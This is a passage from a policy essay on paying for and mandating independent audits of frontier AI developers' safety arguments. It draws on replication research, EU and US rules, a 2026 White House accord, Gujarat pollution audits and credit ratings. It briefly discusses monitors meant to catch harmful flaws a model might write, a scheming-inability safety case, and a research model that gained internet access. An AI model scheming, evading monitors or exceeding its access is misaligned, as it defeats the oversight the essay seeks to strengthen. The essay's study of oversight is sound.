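Most of the money in such a program will go on reports that find nothing serious. Their value depends on how good the reviewer is at finding flaws. Write p for the chance of a serious flaw before the review and d for the chance that the reviewer finds a flaw if there is one. A clean report can come about in two ways: the argument has a flaw and the reviewer missed it, with probability p(1 − d), or it has none, with probability 1 − p. The chance of a flaw after a clean report is therefore

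p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a safety argument has a 20 percent chance of containing a flaw, and a review has a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw if there is one. If the review finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.1 / 0.9, or 11 percent. If nobody reviews the argument, the chance stays at 20 percent.

| Share of flaws the reviewer finds | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
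|---|---|
| 0% (nobody looked) | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 75% | 6% |
| 90% | 2% |

Reviewers may find fewer than half of all flaws. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent papers with nine deliberate major errors to more than 600 referees of the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, the referees found about three. They were unpaid and probably spent a few hours on each paper, so a team with two months should do better, but nobody has measured how much better for safety arguments. After ERROR's first clean review, Wessel used a simulation to estimate a 96 percent chance that at least one error remained in the data, though most such errors would be trivial.

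Lowering the chance of a serious flaw from 20 to 11 percent can be worth a lot to someone whose decision could go either way. Suppose a business would gain $1.5 million from the invented developer's software but lose $10 million if the safety argument has a serious flaw. At 20 percent, it expects to lose $500,000 and should not buy. After a clean report, it expects to gain about $390,000 and should buy. A clean report is 90 percent likely, so the review is worth about $350,000 to this one customer before anyone knows the result. A business that would have bought the software anyway, or would never have bought it, gains nothing from a clean report.

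Customers get this benefit only if the funder publishes clean reports. Suppose reviewers examine half of all safety arguments and the funder publishes only the flaws they find. A customer who sees no published flaw in an argument can't tell whether it passed review or was never reviewed, and should put the chance of a serious flaw at about 16 percent. If the funder also published the clean reports, the customer could put the chance at 11 percent for arguments that passed review and 20 percent for those that weren't reviewed.

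Reviewers may not bother to write up a search that found nothing, so the funder should hold back the last part of the fee until they do. The report should list the claims the reviewers attacked, how they attacked them, how long they spent and which parts they never reached. A statement such as "we tried for three weeks to write flaws that the monitor would miss, and it caught 96 of 100" gives a customer far more information than "we found no significant problems".

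### Where a safety argument differs from a study

The comparison with replication works best for tests. A reviewer with access can rerun the monitor on the planted flaws much as an economist reruns code. But the test might give the same result every time and still be misleading, because the planted flaws are easier to spot than real ones. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication can share a faulty measure, in which case the result will replicate perfectly but mean something other than what it appears to.

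Much of a safety argument is also a forecast, which reviewers cannot check by rerunning a study. The hypothetical developer must assume that its model will seldom attempt harm over the next six months, and no one can observe those months in advance. Reviewers can ask whether the reasoning is sound, whether similar forecasts have come true and what early signs would show that this one was failing. These questions are useful, but two competent reviewers may answer them differently. People also disagree about what counts as a successful replication, but in SCORE's case they at least had the same new data to examine.

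Safety arguments also go out of date, sometimes because of the developer's own work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that DeepMind's argument relied on its model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, and that some of these abilities make a product more useful. The company was therefore likely building abilities that would undermine its argument. The reviewers recommend that developers state how long a safety case remains valid, and they wanted DeepMind to specify what behavior would invalidate its case. SCORE published results in 2026 on papers from 2009 to 2018. Even if reviewing a safety argument took a tenth as long, the review would often arrive after the developer had replaced the model.

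The evidence is usually private as well. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that researchers in another part of SCORE could reproduce most results when the original authors had shared their data and code, but most authors had not. AI developers have stronger reasons than most academics to keep their evidence secret. A funder can therefore pay a fixed fee for a thorough adversarial review of an argument's logic and published evidence, but reviewers may be unable to check a claim that rests on internal logs.

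Because of these differences, a funder can't use the share of studies that failed to replicate, roughly half in SCORE, to estimate how many safety arguments are wrong. The 20 percent used in these examples is an assumption. Reviewing a few dozen randomly chosen arguments would give a better estimate, which is a good reason to fund some reviews even if none of them finds a catastrophe.

### Grants for this kind of work

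Funders have put a lot of money into AI safety research but have seldom offered it specifically for attacking a developer's published argument. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. That March the UK's AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, for research on safeguards, control of AI systems and related problems. In September the British government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of checking AI systems. Someone who wanted to test whether planted flaws resemble real ones could plausibly have applied to any of these. A proposal to spend four months looking for flaws in one company's safety case would have fit less well, because it promises no new method and may find nothing.

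The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked part-time and came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London. Similar teams could do more such reviews if someone paid them. At the rate assumed here, a £200,000 grant would cover about two reviews of that size and leave some money to check the developer's reply.

Replication funders might also extend their work to AI. According to Lehmann, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has supported the Institute for Replication. By August 2024, ERROR had applied to the Swiss National Science Foundation for money to check AI research. In *ERЯOR*, a 2026 conference abstract, Elson, Hussey and colleagues say they want to estimate whether error detection is worth its cost, counting the later grants that build on flawed research. Nobody has made that estimate for AI safety arguments, where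 a missed flaw could do much more harm than a wasted grant.

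## Requiring audits by law or agreement

A developer can ignore a bounty or a prize-winning essay, and it can refuse to show its logs to a reviewer funded by someone else. A mandate creates consequences for refusing an audit. It can be set by statute or by contract. A government department can require audits in its contract to buy a model, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and a large customer or an insurer could do the same.

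Mandates make developers commission audits they would never have paid for otherwise, and can compel access that no grant could buy. But a mandate alone doesn't ensure careful work. Suppose a law requires the invented developer to "obtain an independent audit every year" without saying what the audit must include. One firm offers to spend three months writing realistic flaws and running the monitor on them, for $1 million. Another offers to confirm in two weeks, for $60,000, that the company has a monitor and a written procedure for using it. Both audits would satisfy the law, and a company that only wants to comply will hire the cheaper firm. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that compulsory audits can even be false.

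### What the rule has to settle

Laws on frontier AI usually determine whom to cover by how much computing was used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code for such models assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to update it. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test exempts startups from these duties, but it would also exempt a company like Safe Superintelligence, however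 capable its model, as long as its revenue stayed low.

The rule also needs to specify what triggers an audit. If only a public release does, audits will miss models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model that gained internet access at OpenAI in September 2026. If audits follow a fixed schedule, one in January provides little information about a model that appears in March. Brundage and colleagues would combine deep periodic assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. For the invented developer, that could mean a yearly check that engineers inspect what the monitor flags, and a new test whenever the company replaces the model or the monitor.

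The auditor also needs a standard to audit against. A fixed list of tests is easy to enforce, but developers can train their models to pass the tests, and the list soon goes out of date. Auditing a company against its own promises is flexible, but favors companies that promise little. Asking the auditor whether the risks are acceptably low addresses what the public wants to know, but leads to more disputes about the answer. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify the company's claims, compare its practices with the law and with the best in the industry, and choose their own measures where the company's are poor.

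A law that lets anyone call themselves an auditor encourages audits like the $60,000 one. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation, with endorsements for specialties. A nonprofit would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as a board oversees the accountants of American public companies. The entry requirements are hard to choose. For example, requiring ten years of audit experience would admit accounting firms but exclude most of the people who have examined frontier models.

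Publishing audit reports involves a similar trade-off. Developers will show more to an auditor who reports only to a regulator, but then customers learn nothing. A reasonable compromise is to publish the audit's scope, conclusion and unresolved objections, and give the full report to the regulator.

Finally, the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it has to exceed what a company saves by disobeying. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and the maximum fine for skipping it is the same. A company that expects to pay the fine one time in ten saves $1 million by skipping the audit and loses $100,000 on average. Under the AI Act, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, so even a 1 percent chance of paying that much costs it $3 million on average.

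### The European rules

The AI Act does not require developers to hire an outside auditor. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must evaluate them and document attempts to make them misbehave, but a recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* allows "internal or independent external testing".

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and must give them suitable access, for instance to the model's internals and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators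 and failed. The Code's example of such efforts is a public call open for 20 business days.

The exception for failed searches is understandable, since companies can't obey the rule if no auditor is available. But it weakens the mandate most when auditors are scarcest, and a company that offers a low fee and a three-week deadline may get no applicants. Signing the Code is also optional, and Meta declined to sign when it came out in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show their compliance in other ways.

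The European Commission can also order an evaluation itself. *Article 92* allows its AI Office to evaluate a model when a company's documents don't establish whether it is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, and to appoint independent experts to do the work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, describes how these evaluations work. Evaluators can get access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that run it and everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission can make the company switch off logging so that it can't see what the evaluators try. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

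On paper, this is better access than any reviewer has obtained by negotiation. But the Commission is not required to use the power, so a model might never be examined. And when the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research would therefore have to explain their agreements with leading developers. This safeguard is sensible, but it may disqualify some of the few people able to do the job.

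### Disclosure laws in the American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large AI developers to disclose information. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can meet this requirement by truthfully reporting that no outsider was involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, and a new state office will oversee it.

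The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) cites these two laws, the AI Act and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 as reasons why evaluation is becoming a core part of governing frontier AI. It also notes that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the company or by vendors it has chosen, and proposes a federal clearinghouse to change that. Both observations can be true because a disclosure law makes it embarrassing to have no outside check and gives critics material to work with, but lets the company decide whether to have one.

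| Rule | Must an outsider check? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | No, but the company must disclose outsiders' involvement | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No, but the company must make similar disclosures | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
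| White House accord | Yes, by voluntary promise | None |

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law requires an audit of frontier AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary for developers, and Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* says the order does not require a license or approval.

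*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, combined with an override of state AI laws. A power to block would create demand for audits even if the bill never mentioned them, because officials would need evidence that a model is unsafe to defend their decision in court. In the House, a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

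Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The draft would have required no license for evaluators and let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic promised to revise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Without licensing, small evaluators could take part, but so could the firm with the two-week audit. Requiring proof of imminent catastrophe would make most audit findings useless for blocking a release, since an auditor is much more likely to find that the evidence for safety is weak than that catastrophe is imminent.

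None of this is close to becoming law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill in mid-September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but wider bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who vowed to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

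### The White House accord

With Congress stalled, the closest thing to a national audit requirement is a two-page accord that Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. In it, each company promises four layers of protection: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives all the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign.

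The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies (with SpaceX now named in place of xAI, which it owns) agreed with the government's AI task force to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, in the words of a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

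The order of these dates is odd, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls the auditors will examine. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has reported, and would then have to rely on the company's own account of its compliance.

The scope of the audits is a bigger problem. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which follows the text closely, describes the auditor's task as assessing whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". At the invented developer, an auditor could confirm that the monitor reads every change and that engineers inspect each warning, and give the company a clean report because the monitor is operating as intended. The auditor would have no duty to ask whether the monitor catches the flaws that the model would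 really write, because that is a question about the safety argument.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who may do these assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits, and one might hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but anyone can check the complaint against the accord's text.

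The accord will probably have the least effect on Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have outside evaluators and could try to count them as the auditor. It matters more for the other signatories. Asking each company in early 2027 for its auditor's name, the scope of the work and the date of the report should show how much the accord achieved.

### Mandates already in operation

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a mandate can lead to few published audits. Since July 2023 the city has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries and found them on 18, fewer than 5 percent.

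The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it. An outsider cannot tell which. The city could have investigated, but it relied on complaints from job applicants, who seldom know that software has rejected them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had received two complaints in about two years. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

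The auditor only compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the women's rate is half the men's, and the employer must publish that ratio. The law does not require the employer to fix the tool or stop using it. An AI law with the same structure would require the invented developer to publish the monitor's 96 percent catch rate, but would not require it to change anything.

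The EU's Digital Services Act has done better at getting audits written. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit each year. The EU names them individually, so a company can't decide for itself that it is exempt. The first reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors must not have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and platforms must publish the reports. If the audit opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will change or why it won't.

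The Act is weaker on the standard auditors apply. It uses words such as "timely" and "diligent" without defining them, and in several of the first reports the auditor tested the platform against the platform's own definitions. The same would happen with AI if a law required "adequate" safeguards and let developers define the word. Large accounting and consulting firms wrote most of the first reports. They know how to check whether a company follows a procedure, which is a different skill from judging whether the procedure protects anyone.

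Some governments do the checking themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts, large online platforms and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to be more involved where accidents could hurt many outsiders, where risks were uncertain, where the information was sensitive and where a few companies dominated the industry. In nuclear cybersecurity, companies help design the audit and collect evidence, but only public bodies judge the result.

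For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could examine governance and security, and run tests that only require sending a model questions and reading its answers. The comparison describes what governments have chosen without measuring whether the audits worked, so it is better evidence of what is feasible than of what is best. It does suggest that serious public oversight takes many people, and Stein and colleagues think a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff. The chairs of the EU code want 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit, and warn that the Commission will lose candidates to the UK's AI Security Institute unless it pays more and hires faster.

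### How many audits the field could do

A legislature can order audits much faster than anyone can train auditors. Suppose, with invented inputs, that 300 specialists can do this work and give half their time to it, leaving the rest for research, training and public criticism. They supply 150 person-years a year. If a thorough audit takes 2.5 person-years, the whole field can do

300 × 0.5 / 2.5 = 60 audits a year

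Whether that is enough depends on what triggers an audit. The examples below are based on 15 companies, the upper figure from the chairs of the EU code, and an assumed four major releases per company each year.

| What the law requires | Audits a year | Share of the field's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One company-wide audit a year | 15 | 25% |
| An audit of every major release | 60 | 100% |
| Both | 75 | 125% |
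| An audit of each of 300 models above a fixed computing threshold | 300 | 500% |

If the law required both, 15 audits would be waiting after one year and 30 after two. A developer joining the queue would then wait six months, by which time it might have replaced the model. Regulators could instead accept quicker audits. Spreading 150 person-years over 300 models leaves half a person-year for each, about what METR spent at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 on a single kind of risk.

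The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it treats specialists as interchangeable. Sixty audits that all need a biologist will take longer if only 20 of the 300 people know biology. But audits may get faster as auditors reuse their tools and let AI do some of the checking. The accord should not strain anyone, since six audits of this size would take 15 person-years, a tenth of the total. A shortage of auditors would therefore be a poor excuse for missing the deadline.

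### Whether a poor audit is better than none

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and Local Law 144 suggests that this worry is justified. Bad audits can also do harm, because customers who would have been cautious about an unexamined model may relax when they see a certificate, and filling in forms takes up time that specialists could spend looking for flaws.

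Audit costs also weigh more heavily on small companies. At the low end of the estimates by Brundage and colleagues, a basic audit costs $300,000. That is 6 percent of revenue for a startup that earns $5 million a year, and 0.003 percent for a company that earns $10 billion. Desai warns that if smaller companies cannot afford assurance, gaps will open across the market. The EU code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies. A government or philanthropist could also pay part of the fee, which is better than an exemption if the small company's model is as dangerous as a large one's.

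Mandates can also entrench the firms that perform the audits. Four accounting firms audit most large American companies, and after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, regulators had reason to fear losing another. An AI regulator with three licensed auditors would have the same problem, since revoking one license would leave only two. More small specialist groups would stay in business if the regulator gave them provisional licenses and let them audit jointly with larger firms.

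However, voluntary review reaches only the developers who agree to it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six of ten developers welcome reviewers and four refuse. Each of the six has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw in its safety argument, while each of the four has a 40 percent chance, because companies with something to hide are more likely to refuse. On average, 2.2 of the ten arguments are flawed, and 1.6 of those belong to the developers that refuse review.

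If voluntary reviewers find half the flaws they look for, they find 0.3 on average. Auditors under a mandate look at all ten companies, so they find 0.55 even if they catch only a quarter of the flaws. The mandate finds more flaws than voluntary review as long as its auditors catch more than about 14 percent of serious flaws. An auditor who spends three months attacking the monitor should easily exceed that rate, but one who spends two weeks confirming that the monitor exists probably would not.

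The case for a mandate is therefore stronger when the unwilling developers are riskier and the audits are more thorough. That favors starting with one thorough company-wide audit a year for each of the few largest developers, and adding release audits as more people learn to do them. The annual audits would use a quarter of the field's capacity in the example above. If a legislature orders 300 audits at once, many will be done by people who have never examined a frontier model.

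## Deciding who pays the reviewer and who chooses them

A law or agreement can require every developer to have an audit and still leave each developer in charge of its auditor. Under the White House accord, for example, each company hires its own auditor, so it chooses the auditor, pays them, and decides whether to renew their contract. A developer can use any of these powers to influence the verdict, though people tend to worry most about the money.

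### How each power can bend a verdict

Whoever funds the review decides how much work the reviewer can do. If the hypothetical developer offers $60,000 for a two-week audit, even an honest auditor will learn little about whether the monitor catches realistic flaws. The developer can also avoid an awkward question without influencing the reviewer's answer, either by paying only for work on other questions or by keeping the reviewer too busy to ask it.

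A developer that chooses its own reviewer can distort the result even if nobody lies. Suppose five honest reviewers would put the chance that a harmful flaw reaches a customer at 2, 4, 6, 9 and 14 percent, and customers will accept at most 5 percent. Three of the five would reject the safety argument. A developer that has read their earlier work can guess who is likely to be lenient and hire the reviewer who would say 2 percent. The public is then told, truthfully, that an independent expert approved the argument. The same thing can happen when a charity pays the fee, if the developer still chooses the reviewer.

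Whoever decides whether to renew a reviewer's contract can influence its verdict, because the reviewer hopes for future business. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from each client, and expects to keep a client for five more years after a favorable verdict but only one more after an unfavorable one. An unfavorable verdict then costs it $800,000 in future profit, four times its profit from the current audit. Fixing this year's fee in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor would lose the money on later contracts.

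### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a regulator takes these powers away from the audited company comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private firm to audit them every year. For each audit, the firm visits three times, measures air and wastewater pollutants, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

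Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) that audit reports were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back on audits or given them up for consulting, because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

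In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator ran an experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants in the old system and changed four things for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $950, which covered the cost of a proper audit and a modest profit.
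3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20 percent of visits. They repeated the auditor's measurements at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

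Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system and found that its auditors had underreported pollution. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors had reported 73 percent of the plants as just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

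The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly in the new one, where plants no longer hired them and someone checked their work. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants responded by cutting pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the smaller fall in air pollution could have been chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants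 in the old system account for part of the result, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimated effect.

The reforms were fairly cheap. In a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers put the extra cost at about $400 per plant a year for proper audits and $180 for back-checks. They valued the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, using the charges that China and Colombia impose on polluters. They considered this estimate very rough and could not measure precisely what plants had spent on reducing pollution, so they did not conclude that the benefits exceeded the costs.

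### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment tested the four changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks or the bonus.

Each change may also depend on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would attract business even with a flat fee. If nobody checked the readings, an assigned auditor could keep the fee, measure nothing and accept a bribe. If the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit, honest auditors would lose money. A funder who sets up a central pool without back-checks therefore can't expect an 80 percent fall in false reports.

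Duflo and colleagues found that when the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, which suggests that auditors became more honest. But they introduced the bonus everywhere in the new system at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. They also found tentative evidence that back-checks helped. Auditors in the old system reported more accurately if a college had recently back-checked one of their clients.

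The old system already limited each audit firm to three years with a plant. This had not prevented false reports, presumably because the plant could hire another lenient firm. A rule that makes AI developers change auditors every few years would have the same weakness if developers choose the replacement.

Back-checks would be harder to apply to an AI safety argument. A second team could repeat a fifth of a reviewer's tests on the invented developer's monitor and compare the results. But it could not measure whether the model will behave the same way when nobody is testing it. If pay depended on agreement about such questions, reviewers would try to guess what the second team would say. An accuracy bonus therefore makes sense for tests and measurements, but not for judgments.

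Random assignment also requires enough reviewers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three teams in the world can assess a biological danger, and one is busy and another has a conflict of interest, only the third can be assigned.

### More inspections, but few heavier penalties

Honest reports reduce pollution only if plants expect to be penalized when a report shows violations. A parallel experiment in Gujarat gives some idea of what happens when officials find more violations but seldom impose heavier penalties. The researchers hired the regulator's recently retired staff to inspect about 480 randomly selected plants more often. These plants averaged 3.1 inspections a year, compared with 1.4 for a similar number of other plants.

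The regulator then cited the more heavily inspected plants more than twice as often, 0.35 times per plant compared with 0.15. It also threatened more of them with closure, but it did not impose noticeably more of the expensive penalties, such as cutting off electricity or requiring new equipment. Pollution was about 0.10 standard deviations lower at these plants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

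Duflo and colleagues suggest that extra inspections had little effect because several steps separate an inspection from a serious penalty. The regulator may also have already known about the worst polluters. Their analysis was preliminary, and its margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as that of the audit reforms, so it doesn't prove that inspections are useless. But a funder who judged the program by the number of violations found would have considered it a great success.

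### Credit ratings and who pays for them

In Gujarat, the payer, the method of choosing auditors and the amount of checking all changed at once, so credit ratings provide better evidence about the effect of who pays. A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and it can charge either the investors who use its ratings or the companies that issue the bonds.

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In the years between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during this period and rose to match them once S&P began charging issuers. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, meaning those that were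 likely to bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality. A general change in how S&P judged bonds would probably have raised other ratings too.

However, more generous ratings can be just as accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that a contract between an issuer and an agency should help the agency get private information. Klement's *Are issuer paid ratings really better* describes Qin and Zhou's 2023 comparison of S&P, which issuers pay, with EJR, which investors pay. S&P predicted defaults more reliably and with fewer false alarms. The comparison covers only two agencies, and S&P may simply have more staff and better data, but it shows that taking issuers' money doesn't always make an agency worse.

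Payment by the issuer may encourage leniency while also improving access to information. People who review AI developers can get that information without being paid by the developer. METR got access to four developers' internal models without charging any of them, and a law can require developers to give access. A funder should therefore try to have the developer supply the evidence while someone else chooses and pays the reviewer.

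Separating jobs within an organization may also help. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which Griffin and Tang found that one rating agency's surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team did. An evaluator that sells services to developers could similarly separate the staff who win contracts from those who write verdicts.

### Inspecting the auditors

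A government can also let companies keep hiring their auditors but check the auditors' work. The United States does this with financial accounts. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting fraud, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars for consulting as well as audits. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the country's financial markets regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

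Investors seem to trust accounts more when someone inspects the auditors. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) draws on the fact that inspections began to affect different companies at different times. Investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings news after the inspection regime applied to its auditor. The finding is about how credible the accounts seemed, which can differ from how accurate they were.

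Publishing inspection results can also give clients a reason to want a good auditor. *The association between PCAOB inspection reports and seasoned equity offering discounting* examines companies that sold new shares. Among clients of smaller audit firms, which the PCAOB inspects every three years, those whose auditor had a poor inspection report sold the new shares at larger discounts. Weak companies may hire weak auditors, so the report might not have caused the whole difference.

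A regulator can also become less strict. In June 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to overhaul its inspections, according to *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026). That month the board also proposed to drop some 2024 standards. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that one of them would have required the largest audit firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. An inspector of AI auditors could lose its powers in the same way. Publishing inspection reports would at least let outsiders notice if standards fell.

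Inspection is probably the easiest reform to add to the White House accord, because developers could keep the auditors they have already hired. An inspector could choose one audit in five at random, read the full working papers and rerun some of the tests. Developers would still choose their auditors, but a lenient auditor would risk public embarrassment.

### Donors, governments, insurers and customers

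A funder who wants to take the choice of reviewer away from developers still needs a source of money, and each possible source has its own interests.

Donors can act quickly and pay for research on questions that no company wants answered. But in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors also decide whether to renew their grants, so an evaluator that gets 60 percent of its money from one foundation may avoid conclusions the foundation would dislike. An evaluator with ten equal donors would lose only a tenth of its funding if one of them left. METR lists many supporters, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation.

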